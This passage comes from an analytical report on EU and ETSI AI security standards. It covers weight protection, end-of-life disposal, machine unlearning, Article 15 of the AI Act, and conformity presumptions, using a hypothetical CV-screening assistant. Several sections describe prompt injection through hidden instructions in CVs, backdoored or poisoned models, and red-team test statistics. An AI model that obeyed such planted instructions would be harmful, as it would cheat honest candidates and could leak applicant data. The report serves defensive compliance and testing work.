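The exemption also fails to account for other reasons to protect weights. The software firm's fine-tuned version may contain traces of past applications, which remain private even if a better model is available for free. ETSI's vaguer provision has no such exemption, so a developer that follows EN 304 223 must still protect any weights that could be confidential.

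If someone steals the weights, the incident commitment in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official text of the chapter, commits signatories to reporting a serious breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. Signatories make no such commitment to customers, so the software firm might first learn from the press that its fine-tuned model was stolen, unless its contract entitles it to a warning.

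### Two provisions on end of life

An AI system reaches the end of its life when an organisation stops running it. ETSI's end-of-life phase also covers transferring a model or its training data to a new owner. EN 304 223 has one provision for each event.

Under Provision 5.5.1-1, a developer or system operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model has to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". This is clear enough if a firm sells its fine-tuned model and keeps no right to it. But if the firm sells a half share and continues to use the model, a literal reading would require it to destroy what it has just agreed to share. The sensible reading is that the firm has to destroy any copies it no longer has a right to keep.

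ETSI says that disposal prevents security problems from passing from one AI system to another. But deleting the seller's copy of a model doesn't fix a problem in the copy the buyer receives. If the model has a backdoor, the buyer gets it too and has to rely on its own tests to find it.

Provision 5.5.1-2 requires a developer or operator that decides to decommission a model or system to involve the data custodians again and to delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't mention weights. They could count as data because they are numbers in a file, and the principle's title refers to "data and model disposal". It would be strange to delete the settings and keep the model, but a firm that wanted to keep its weights could find some support in the wording.

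The duty also depends on who decommissions what. If the employer cancels its contract, it decommissions its own system and has to delete its own data. The software firm still runs the assistant for other customers, so it hasn't decommissioned anything, and this provision doesn't require it to delete the employer's CVs from its logs. To have them deleted, the employer has to rely on its contract or data protection law.

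### Copies that remain

Suppose the laboratory retires and deletes its model but lets the software firm keep using the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning usually adjusts existing weights rather than creating new ones, so a complete fine-tuned copy still contains most of the original. Anyone who steals that copy gets something close to the deleted model.

Neither of ETSI's two provisions deals with fine-tuned copies of a decommissioned model. The laboratory can reasonably claim that its copy is a different model from the one it decommissioned. However, the Code asks each signatory to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, and the copy may be as dangerous as the original, so under the Code the laboratory would do best to protect the copy as it would the original. The Code's register of devices would help the laboratory find every copy. The asset inventory under EN 304 223 could also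 help if the laboratory lists fine-tuned versions in it.

Deleting a model achieves less if its weights are already public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The developer can still delete its private training data and logs, and provision 5.5.1-2 would require it to do so when it decommissions the model. But the developer should keep publishing the model's hashes so that people can check the weights they download.

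Under the Code, the commitment to protect a model's weights ends once they are available for download, whether the laboratory or a thief published them. There is some sense in this, since nobody can make the weights secret again, and the laboratory still has to report any theft and protect its other models.

### Machine unlearning

Training data can also remain in a model after the developer has deleted the files that held it. Deleting the weights as well solves the problem. The problem is harder if the software firm has to remove one employer's past applications from a model it still runs for others.

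Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights to try to remove the influence of particular data. A filter that stops the model from giving out addresses is not unlearning. The addresses may still be in the weights, and a thief who copies the weights can run them without the filter.

The ideal result is a model that never saw the data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, use a definition that compares the unlearned model with one retrained from the start without it. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any outcome that someone might test,

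P(unlearned) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ measure how far the results may differ. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. Otherwise it is approximate.

Suppose a model that never saw Anna's application would still guess her home address correctly 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearned model could give the right address at most about 1.2% of the time. With ε = 3 and δ = 0, the limit rises to about 20%. A supplier's promise of "approximate unlearning" therefore guarantees very little unless it states ε and δ.

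If the applications were only in the firm's own fine-tuning data, the firm can achieve exact unlearning quite easily by fine-tuning the laboratory's original model again without them, just as it would to remove poisoned applications. To remove text used in the first stage of training, the laboratory would have to retrain the model from the start, which could cost tens of millions of dollars.

Approximate methods take less computation, but nobody can compute ε and δ directly for a large model, because that would mean comparing the full range of models that each procedure could produce. Researchers instead use substitute tests, such as checking whether a membership inference attack can still tell that Anna's application was in the training data. If that attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Marino and colleagues reviewed the research and found that current methods usually fail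 against new attacks that start from different assumptions. They also found that unlearning mostly fails to remove data poisoning, partly because the developer first has to find all the poisoned examples.

Unlearning can make privacy worse. Removing some people's data can expose others whose data is similar. If unlearning removes too much of the influence of Anna's data, the model's unusually poor performance on that data may reveal that it was used in training. Models also tend to become less accurate as developers remove more data by approximate methods.

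Marino and colleagues consider differential privacy a safer choice against confidentiality attacks. This training method limits how much any one record can affect the model, so the protection is there from the start. But the developer has to choose it before training, so the software firm cannot apply it to a model that the laboratory has already trained. Marino and colleagues argue that approximate unlearning remains useful for such a firm.

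An assessor who wants proof of deletion should therefore check the training records as well as the model. If the firm claims to have fine-tuned again without the employer's applications, a log of the data it used is better evidence than any number of failed attacks on the new model. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail for models and datasets, but neither end-of-life provision requires them to record what they deleted or to show anyone that they deleted it.

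### A hosted model that disappears

A hosted model can also be withdrawn while customers still depend on it. If the laboratory switches off its model in the middle of a hiring round, the assistant stops working, and the employer may be unable to reproduce the score of a rejected candidate who complains.

No provision of EN 304 223 clearly requires the laboratory to give notice of withdrawal. Some provisions cover model updates, but withdrawal is not obviously an update. The duty to involve data custodians may help a little, since the laboratory arguably has to involve the software firm, as custodian of the fine-tuning data, before deleting the fine-tuned version. But an email on the last day might count as involvement, and a firm that used the model without fine-tuning it would not be entitled even to that.

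ETSI could require notice of planned withdrawals, with an exception for urgent risks. A fixed notice period for every withdrawal would be simpler, but it could be dangerous in an emergency. Under the Code, signatories withdraw a model when necessary to keep its risks acceptable, and they shouldn't have to leave a dangerous model running for three months to give a customer such as a recruiter notice.

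Until then, the software firm has to negotiate a notice period and prepare a replacement. It could keep its past applications so that it can fine-tune another laboratory's model quickly. But that would expose thousands of people's personal details to theft for longer.

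## What counts as appropriate security, and how it is tested

ETSI's standard does not define "withstand" or "proportionate", and the EU's AI Act does not define "appropriate" either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Filtering job applications is a high-risk use, so the CV-screening assistant will have to meet this requirement once the high-risk rules take effect. The duty falls on the software firm as the provider, the Act's term for whoever places a system on the market under its own name. The employer is a deployer, meaning that it uses the system under its own authority.

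### The text of Article 15

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article. Six concern risks specific to AI, one concerns process and one concerns documentation.

Under paragraph 5, high-risk systems have to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how people can use a system, what it produces or how well it performs. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN-CENELEC copied this list almost word for word into the scope of prEN 18282, so prompt injection is missing from both.

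In the first paragraph of the article, "appropriate" sets a level of security, while in the list of attacks, "where appropriate" determines whether a provider needs a measure at all. The software firm fine-tunes the laboratory's model, so a backdoor in that model could carry over into the assistant. The firm might argue that measures against model poisoning are not appropriate for it because it cannot inspect the model, but the threat is relevant even if it is hard to defend against, and the firm can still limit the harm a poisoned model could do. A firm that trains its own small model from scratch has a much stronger argument for leaving out these measures, since it uses no pre-trained component that someone could have poisoned.

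It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV fits the description well enough, because candidates are allowed to submit a CV but not to choose its score. A recruiter who manipulates the assistant to favour a friend fits it less well, because the employer has authorised the recruiter to use the system. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes foreseeable misuse into account as well as third parties, so a careful provider would test for both kinds of manipulation.

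*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as concerned with how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, rather than with theft of the model. That fits the opening sentence of paragraph 5, which covers attempts to alter a system, because copying a model's weights does not alter it. But the paragraph also lists confidentiality attacks, which CEN-CENELEC defines to include extracting a model through its outputs, so a provider that ignored theft altogether would be taking a risk.

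Lawyers also disagree about whether the article requires organisational measures, such as staff training, or only technical ones. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, cites one group of researchers who think the Act leaves this open and another who think a provider needs both kinds of measure. CEN-CENELEC includes both in the scope of its draft but puts a set of organisational controls in an annex of recommendations, so a firm could probably conform without adopting them.

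### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Ludvigsen argues that "appropriate" is weaker than "state of the art" and inconsistent with two other EU laws: the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and the NIS2 Directive, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health. If a law requires the state of the art, an outsider can compare a system with the best techniques in use elsewhere, whereas a requirement for appropriate security leaves the provider to make the first judgement about its own product.

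The three laws are worded more similarly than this suggests. The Cyber Resilience Act requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". NIS2 requires organisations to have security appropriate to the risks, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Article 8 of the AI Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. A provider that ignored a well-known and affordable defence would therefore struggle to call its security appropriate.

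Appropriate security can require less than the state of the art, or more, because it depends on the risks, while the state of the art depends on what is technically possible. If an assistant sorts applications for a summer job at an ice-cream stall and the owner reads them all anyway, the best available defences would be more than the risk warrants. But if an assistant automatically rejects thousands of applicants for nursing jobs, even the best available defences against prompt injection might let too many attacks through. The provider could then meet the state of the art and still fall short of appropriate security, and would have to redesign the assistant or not sell it for that purpose.

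Ludvigsen's criticism is stronger on the question of proof. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a conformity checklist, with questions about which quantitative indicators a firm used to assess its cybersecurity and which thresholds indicate an appropriate level. The Act provides neither indicators nor thresholds. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but names only accuracy and robustness as things to measure, leaving cybersecurity to "any other relevant performance metrics". Even for robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the provisions insufficiently specified and expresses doubt about how much detail the standards will add.

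### How the draft standard defines the level

CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). A free sample of the May 2026 draft contains the contents list, principles, scope and many of the definitions. The requirements are in the paid version, which the German standards body DIN sells from €149.80. The contents list shows the order in which a provider works out what security is appropriate. The last column of this table applies the headings to the assistant.

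| Clause | Step | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the circumstances | Strangers write the CVs, and the assistant has access to the applicant database |
| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities | The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data |
| 8 | Identify threats | A candidate hides an instruction in a CV |
| 9 | Determine the risks | How often this would work, and who would lose an interview |
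| 10 | Select and implement measures | Give no tools to the model that reads CVs |
| 11 | Verify and test | Submit CVs with hidden instructions and count the successes |
| 12 | Document | Record all of this, and write instructions for the employer |

The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a subclause linking them to the measures. If the firm follows these links properly, an assessor can find the measure against any threat and check what any measure is for. This would expose a common form of padding, in which a firm lists dozens of controls that have little to do with its product.

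Whether security is appropriate therefore depends on the circumstances of use, which CEN-CENELEC defines as specific, short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. It distinguishes these from the environment, meaning structural and long-term factors. In recruitment, the fact that strangers write the CVs is part of the environment. A closing date on which 3,000 applications arrive and recruiters stop reading them carefully is a circumstance. A measure that relies on recruiters to notice attacks may be inadequate on that date, even if it was adequate earlier.

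The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, combining its size and probability, and a note refers to harm "to an organization". But when a candidate manipulates a ranking, the main victim is the honest candidate who loses an interview. The employer may still hire someone good and never notice a loss, so a firm that counted only harm to organisations could rate this attack as trivial. The draft also contains the AI Act's broader definition of risk, and its introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the better reading is that firms must also count harm to candidates.

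A firm also cannot show appropriate security with this standard alone, because the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity. The standard's results feed into the provider's overall risk management system rather than a separate one. CEN-CENELEC is writing another standard for that overall system.

In the scope, CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. But according to the draft's contents list, clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is less than a page long, since it and the next clause both begin on page 39. That is enough space for a rule about how a provider should set its own criteria, but probably not for pass marks for each kind of attack. Other clauses, such as the one on "required outcomes", may contain further criteria.

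### The escape clause

The draft's third principle lets a provider replace techniques that "are not reasonably attainable" if it can justify the alternative. Some rule like this seems necessary because a standard takes years to write, and a provider should not have to use a technique from 2026 that attackers have since defeated, or one that does not exist for its kind of model.

The principle does not state for whom a technique has to be unattainable. But the sentence before it says that techniques are not equally mature or available for all types of AI system and all contexts, which suggests that the limit is the state of the technology rather than what a five-person firm can afford. On this reading, the software firm could explain that it cannot search the laboratory's training text for poison because the laboratory does not release the text, but it could not cite the cost of testers as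 a reason to skip adversarial testing.

A good justification would name the technique the firm left out, explain why the firm could not use it, and give evidence that the alternative reduces the same risk. For the uninspected training text, the firm might report how much the assistant's rankings differ from those of recruiters. An employer or regulator could check that comparison, but could not check a statement such as "we consider our existing measures sufficient".

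The principle's legal standing is somewhat uncertain because it appears in the introduction, ahead of the numbered clauses, and uses "can" rather than "may", the verb for permission. But the draft needs to be "interpreted and applied in accordance with" its principles, so a firm has a decent argument for relying on the exception. CEN-CENELEC could remove the doubt by moving the principle into clause 5 and changing "can" to "may".

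### After the public enquiry

The enquiry on the draft opened in May 2026, and in Germany it closed on 15 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard in support of the high-risk rules, EN 18286 on quality management, and describes the rest as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls that standard a fundamental step towards compliance. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists prEN 18282 as under development, alongside drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for prEN 18282, which dates from before the enquiry closed, gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, so on that schedule the firm would have less than 11 months to implement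 the standard.

CEN-CENELEC may publish the May draft of prEN 18282 with few changes. Normally, members comment on a draft during the enquiry and then vote formally on the revised text. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which CEN-CENELEC can publish a standard after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. The drafting committee then leaves the comments for the next version, which it starts to prepare immediately after publication. If CEN-CENELEC uses this procedure for prEN 18282, the clause on generative AI could stay short until the next version, even if every national body asked for more.

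Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wants more openness about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Openness matters here because the legislature left much of the meaning of "appropriate" to a committee, and most job applicants will never read the committee's draft.

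### A certificate, a checklist and a test report

Suppose the employer asks how secure the assistant is, and the software firm sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed assessment against EN 304 223, and a report on a test in which an outside company submitted 1,000 CVs containing hidden instructions. All three are useful, but only the test report contains evidence of what the assistant did under attack.

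ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An auditor examines the organisation and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as process-oriented and notes that it does not specify how to verify compliance with the Act. The certificate would look the same if the firm replaced the assistant's model. It may also cover only part of the firm, so the employer has to check that its scope includes the team that builds the assistant.

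Pötsch likewise finds that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the Act requires. For Article 15, he considers the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, with added controls for AI, a better starting point. He proposes adding four modules to Germany's national security framework, to cover governance, data, models and the platforms that run them. A firm already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 could extend its existing system in this way, but an employer can learn little from the certificate alone about the firm's defences against poisoned data or hidden instructions.

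ETSI TS 104 216 is the companion specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. The employer learns more about the product from an assessment against listed provisions, which can show that the firm limited the assistant's permissions, kept an inventory and tested the assistant before release. But many provisions require an activity, such as a security test, rather than a particular result.

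Buscemi and colleagues make the same distinction between controls, which are assurances about process, and tests of how a system behaves. All seven methods they list for checking human oversight are controls. Of the seven they list for technical robustness and safety under Article 15, five are tests. Only red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is directly about attacks. The other four tests cover matters such as extreme loads, changes in the data and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

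A test result applies only to one version of the assistant, with particular prompts and settings, and to the attacks that the testers thought of. If the laboratory updates its model a week later, the report no longer describes the current product. CEN-CENELEC's contents list includes a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, presumably events such as a model update that require a new test. Noticing such an event and ordering the test are matters of process, so the certificate still has some value.

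### One success in a thousand

Suppose the assistant followed the hidden instruction in one of the 1,000 test CVs. Whether that is a pass depends on how many attacks it will face. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attacks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In this hypothetical example, an employer fills 50 posts a year and receives 300 CVs for each, 2% of which contain a hidden instruction. The software firm has 200 such customers. With p = 0.001, the results are as follows.

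| Situation | Attacks | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 6 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| One employer in a year | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| One attacker with 5,000 tries | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| All the firm's customers in a year | 60,000 | 60 | Almost 100% |

An employer filling a single post could reasonably accept this assistant, but the software firm, with the same test report, should expect about 60 manipulated scores a year. Ludvigsen similarly argues that an error rate above a couple of percent is unacceptable in a system that handles thousands of queries a second.

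The same calculation gives the highest p the employer can accept. If the employer wants no more than a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year and expects 300 attacks, p can be at most about 0.00017, or one in 5,850. For a single post with six attacks, p can be as high as one in 117. The provider therefore has to state how many attacks it assumed whenever an acceptance criterion gives a success rate.

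The test of 1,000 CVs is too small to support the stricter figure. At the 95% confidence level, one success in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.47%. At that rate, the employer's chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be about 76% instead of 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 5,850, testers would need about 17,500 attempts with no successes. A program can generate that many CVs, but the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it generated.

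Real attacks are not independent either. A success rate of one in a thousand could mean that every hidden instruction works once in a thousand tries, or that one particular wording works every time and the other 999 never do. A candidate who picks a wording at random and applies once has the same chance in both cases. But an attacker who can practise will find the wording that always works and can publish it, and it will then work every time for anyone who copies it. Testers should therefore repeat every successful attack several times and report how often it worked.

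The firm can reduce the number of attempts as well as their success rate. If each candidate can apply only once for each post and never sees a score, nobody can practise on the employer's system. This costs little and helps even if the model is no more resistant, although candidates can still practise elsewhere.

Testers also need to know as much as a plausible attacker would. A tester who has read the assistant's scoring instructions can write better attacks, so a firm that wants a flattering result could keep those instructions secret. A CEN-CENELEC subclause covers "attacker knowledge assumptions", and a test report that does not state these assumptions is hard to compare with others.

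Some successes matter more than others. If recruiters who read the shortlisted CVs catch nine manipulated scores out of ten, the employer can expect

300 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.03

undetected successes a year, or about one every 33 years. That seems tolerable for a raised score. It would be much less tolerable if the hidden instruction made the assistant send out the whole applicant database, because catching that afterwards does not bring the data back. For such an outcome, the firm should rely on the design of the system rather than on a low success rate.

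Before seeing the results, the firm should write down which outcomes count, how many attacks it expects and what rate it will accept. Otherwise it can always choose a criterion that it passes. Article 13 of the AI Act gives the employer some help, because the instructions for use must include the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The employer could repeat the calculation with its own number of applicants if the instructions said "one success in 1,000 attempts by testers who knew the prompts", but not if they said only "tested to an appropriate level".

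### Do certificates reward paperwork?

Critics can argue that certification rewards firms for writing documents. An auditor can read a policy in an hour, while a serious attempt to attack the assistant may take weeks. The firm also chooses and pays the auditor, and has little reason to pick a stricter one. It could end up with an excellent procedure for assessing the risk of prompt injection and an assistant that still follows hidden instructions.

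Defenders can reply that some of the paperwork is useful, such as an asset inventory or a procedure for repeating tests after an update. Buscemi and colleagues treat controls and tests as complementary because controls provide accountability and traceability, while tests provide evidence of how the system behaves. This is a good defence of having a process but a weaker defence of the certificate, which shows that an auditor was satisfied with the process on the day of the audit.

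Breach records would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of that difference probably arises because careful firms are more likely to apply, and they would have fewer breaches even without a certificate. Cyber Essentials also checks specific technical measures, such as whether a firm installs security updates promptly, so the figure is weak evidence about certificates for management systems.

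The comparison would be harder still for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is only three years old, and a certified firm may report more incidents simply because it looks for them. A firm that never reads its logs could miss successful attacks on its assistant and truthfully report that it knows of none.

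## When a voluntary standard has legal effect in the European Union

A certificate or test report may persuade an employer that the CV-screening assistant is secure, but a regulator doesn't have to accept either. A harmonised standard can have legal effect once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. If the software firm follows such a standard, a regulator has to presume that the assistant meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless the regulator can show otherwise. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not create this presumption.

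### European, harmonised and cited standards

Under the EU's regulation on standardisation, a European standard counts as harmonised only if CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopted it at the Commission's request to help apply EU harmonisation legislation, such as the AI Act. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission, once satisfied with the finished text, publishes the standard's reference (its number and title) in the Official Journal.

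EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be cited by the Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October. During the three months in between, a firm that followed the whole standard would not have gained a presumption of conformity.

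| Document | Status in December 2026 | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline | European standard | None |
| prEN 18282, on cybersecurity | Draft of a harmonised standard | None unless the Commission cites the final version |
| EN 18286, on quality management | Cited harmonised standard | Yes, though the wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code | None |

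The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, so ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, does not fulfil that request. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations in its entry for the standard. The software firm can still show a regulator what it did to follow the standard, but the regulator doesn't have to presume from this that the firm complies with the law.

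The adoption deadline of 30 September 2026 binds only national standards bodies. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, but no law requires a software firm there to follow it.

The Commission could ask for a harmonised version of EN 304 223, but the text would need a lot of work. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission describes its checklist for assessing AI standards. A standard has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests have to be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the firm's competence or resources. But the first principle in ETSI's standard is about staff training, and the standard never defines "withstand" or "proportionate".

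The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for the AI Act's quality management rules, because the two differ in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The software firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives it no presumption of conformity either.

### How the presumption arises

Article 40 of the AI Act sets out the main route to a presumption. It works together with the EU's general rules on standardisation:

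1. The Commission asks a European standards body for a standard on a particular legal requirement.
2. The body's experts write it. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and the request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
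5. A provider follows the standard, and regulators presume that its system meets those requirements.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The draft prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so even if the Commission cites the final version, the software firm could not rely on it to defend a weak administrator password. A provider that follows only part of a cited standard gains the presumption for the requirements which that part covers.

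Taken literally, Article 40(1) gives EN 18286 no presumption of conformity on its main subject, quality management systems. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the paragraph gives a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems and for certain obligations on general-purpose models. Section 2 includes cybersecurity, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3.

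The legislature seems to have intended otherwise. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both sections. A court would probably give effect to that intention. Until one does, a careful provider would keep its own evidence that it meets Article 17.

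EN 18286 does not help with Article 15, so a firm with excellent quality management under that standard would still have to prove for itself that the assistant's cybersecurity is appropriate.

### How a regulator can rebut it

The presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. Suppose the Commission has cited the final version of prEN 18282 and the software firm claims to follow it. A regulator then submits 100 CVs with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys 20 of them.

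The regulator would first check whether the firm followed the standard. If the firm skipped the required tests, there is no presumption to rebut, and the firm has to prove in some other way that the assistant is secure. The same applies if the failure involves something the standard does not cover, such as the weak password.

If the firm did follow every relevant clause, the regulator must show that the assistant's security is not appropriate to its risks. The 20 successes are good evidence but may not be enough by themselves, because the draft states that no measure stops every attack. The regulator's case would be much stronger if the firm had set itself a limit of one success in 1,000, or if it could easily have removed the permissions that made the attacks harmful.

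If the standard itself is at fault, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would end the presumption for every firm that uses the standard, whereas a successful case against the software firm would affect only that firm's assistant.

### Common specifications

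If standards bodies do not produce an adequate standard, the European Commission can write its own technical rules, called "common specifications". The Commission's *Article 41* page sets out two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, not done enough about fundamental rights, or delivered something that does not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period.

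For cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC have missed the deadline, so the first condition is met. The second is harder to meet while prEN 18282 is planned for publication in January 2027. If publication slipped by a year, the Commission would have a much stronger case.

A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. But a provider that does not follow them must also justify that its own solution meets the legal requirements to at least an equivalent level. Article 40 has no such rule for harmonised standards, so a firm that does not follow prEN 18282 will have to show that it meets Article 15, but will not have to compare its methods with the standard's.

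Common specifications are therefore closer to binding law than harmonised standards, although a firm can still depart from them. The word "mandatory" in the headline of MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* is thus slightly too strong. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to adopt common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. If it adopted common specifications and later cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it would have to repeal the overlapping parts of the specifications.

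### Missed deadlines and a later start

The Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN-CENELEC missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that the experts often struggled to agree on what the standards should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it still had concerns about their structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were.

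The European Parliament and Council responded by delaying parts of the law. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council gave late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among their reasons.

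Sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026, but a text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July and published it on 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days after publication.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Even that extra time could run short. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. If prEN 18282 comes out on 12 January 2027 as planned and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation would come in mid-April. The software firm would then have less than eight months to adapt to a standard that it knows will give it a presumption of conformity. Two deadlines have already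 been missed, so the firm would be unwise to count on having that long.

If the firm lawfully puts its assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Firms therefore have an incentive to launch before that date and change the design as little as possible afterwards.

This may be difficult with a hosted model. If the AI laboratory replaces its model in 2028, a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change in the assistant's design, and the software firm would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements because of a decision it did not make. A firm that wants to rely on the exemption should make sure it can stay on a fixed version of the model.

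### Two court cases

In James Elliott Construction (C-613/14), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal, because such a standard forms part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued a supplier after crushed rock swelled beneath the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and the dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such rock.

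The Court also held that the presumption under EU construction law did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of good enough quality under ordinary sale-of-goods law. By the same reasoning, the software firm could rely on a presumption against a regulator and still lose a contract case against the employer.

In the other case, Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must have free access to the law and these standards were part of it.

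Since October, this reasoning should apply to EN 18286. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German edition from €149.80. But the European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so a job applicant can ask the Commission for a free copy.

The Commission also argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a draft has no legal effects. This is a fair reading of the Court's reasoning, but it gives the public a right to read the text only when it is too late to change it. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, although they may have to buy it first.

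Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about this lack of openness. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But it said it had no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. So outsiders cannot check either claim. Even a headcount would reveal little about who does most of the writing.

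### Does a supplier have a real alternative?

Critics can use the two cases to argue that harmonised standards are binding in practice. A firm that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform, but any other firm has to prove conformity by other means. If those means are too expensive or uncertain, the firm has no real choice, and calling the standard voluntary is misleading. The Court gave this argument some support in Public.Resource.Org when it observed that an alternative such as an individual expert report may be difficult or even impossible for a firm because of the administrative work and cost.

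Whether that is true depends on the product. The AI Act lets the software firm assess its own recruitment system, whether or not it follows harmonised standards. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The firm can therefore ignore prEN 18282 without having to pay for an outside assessment.

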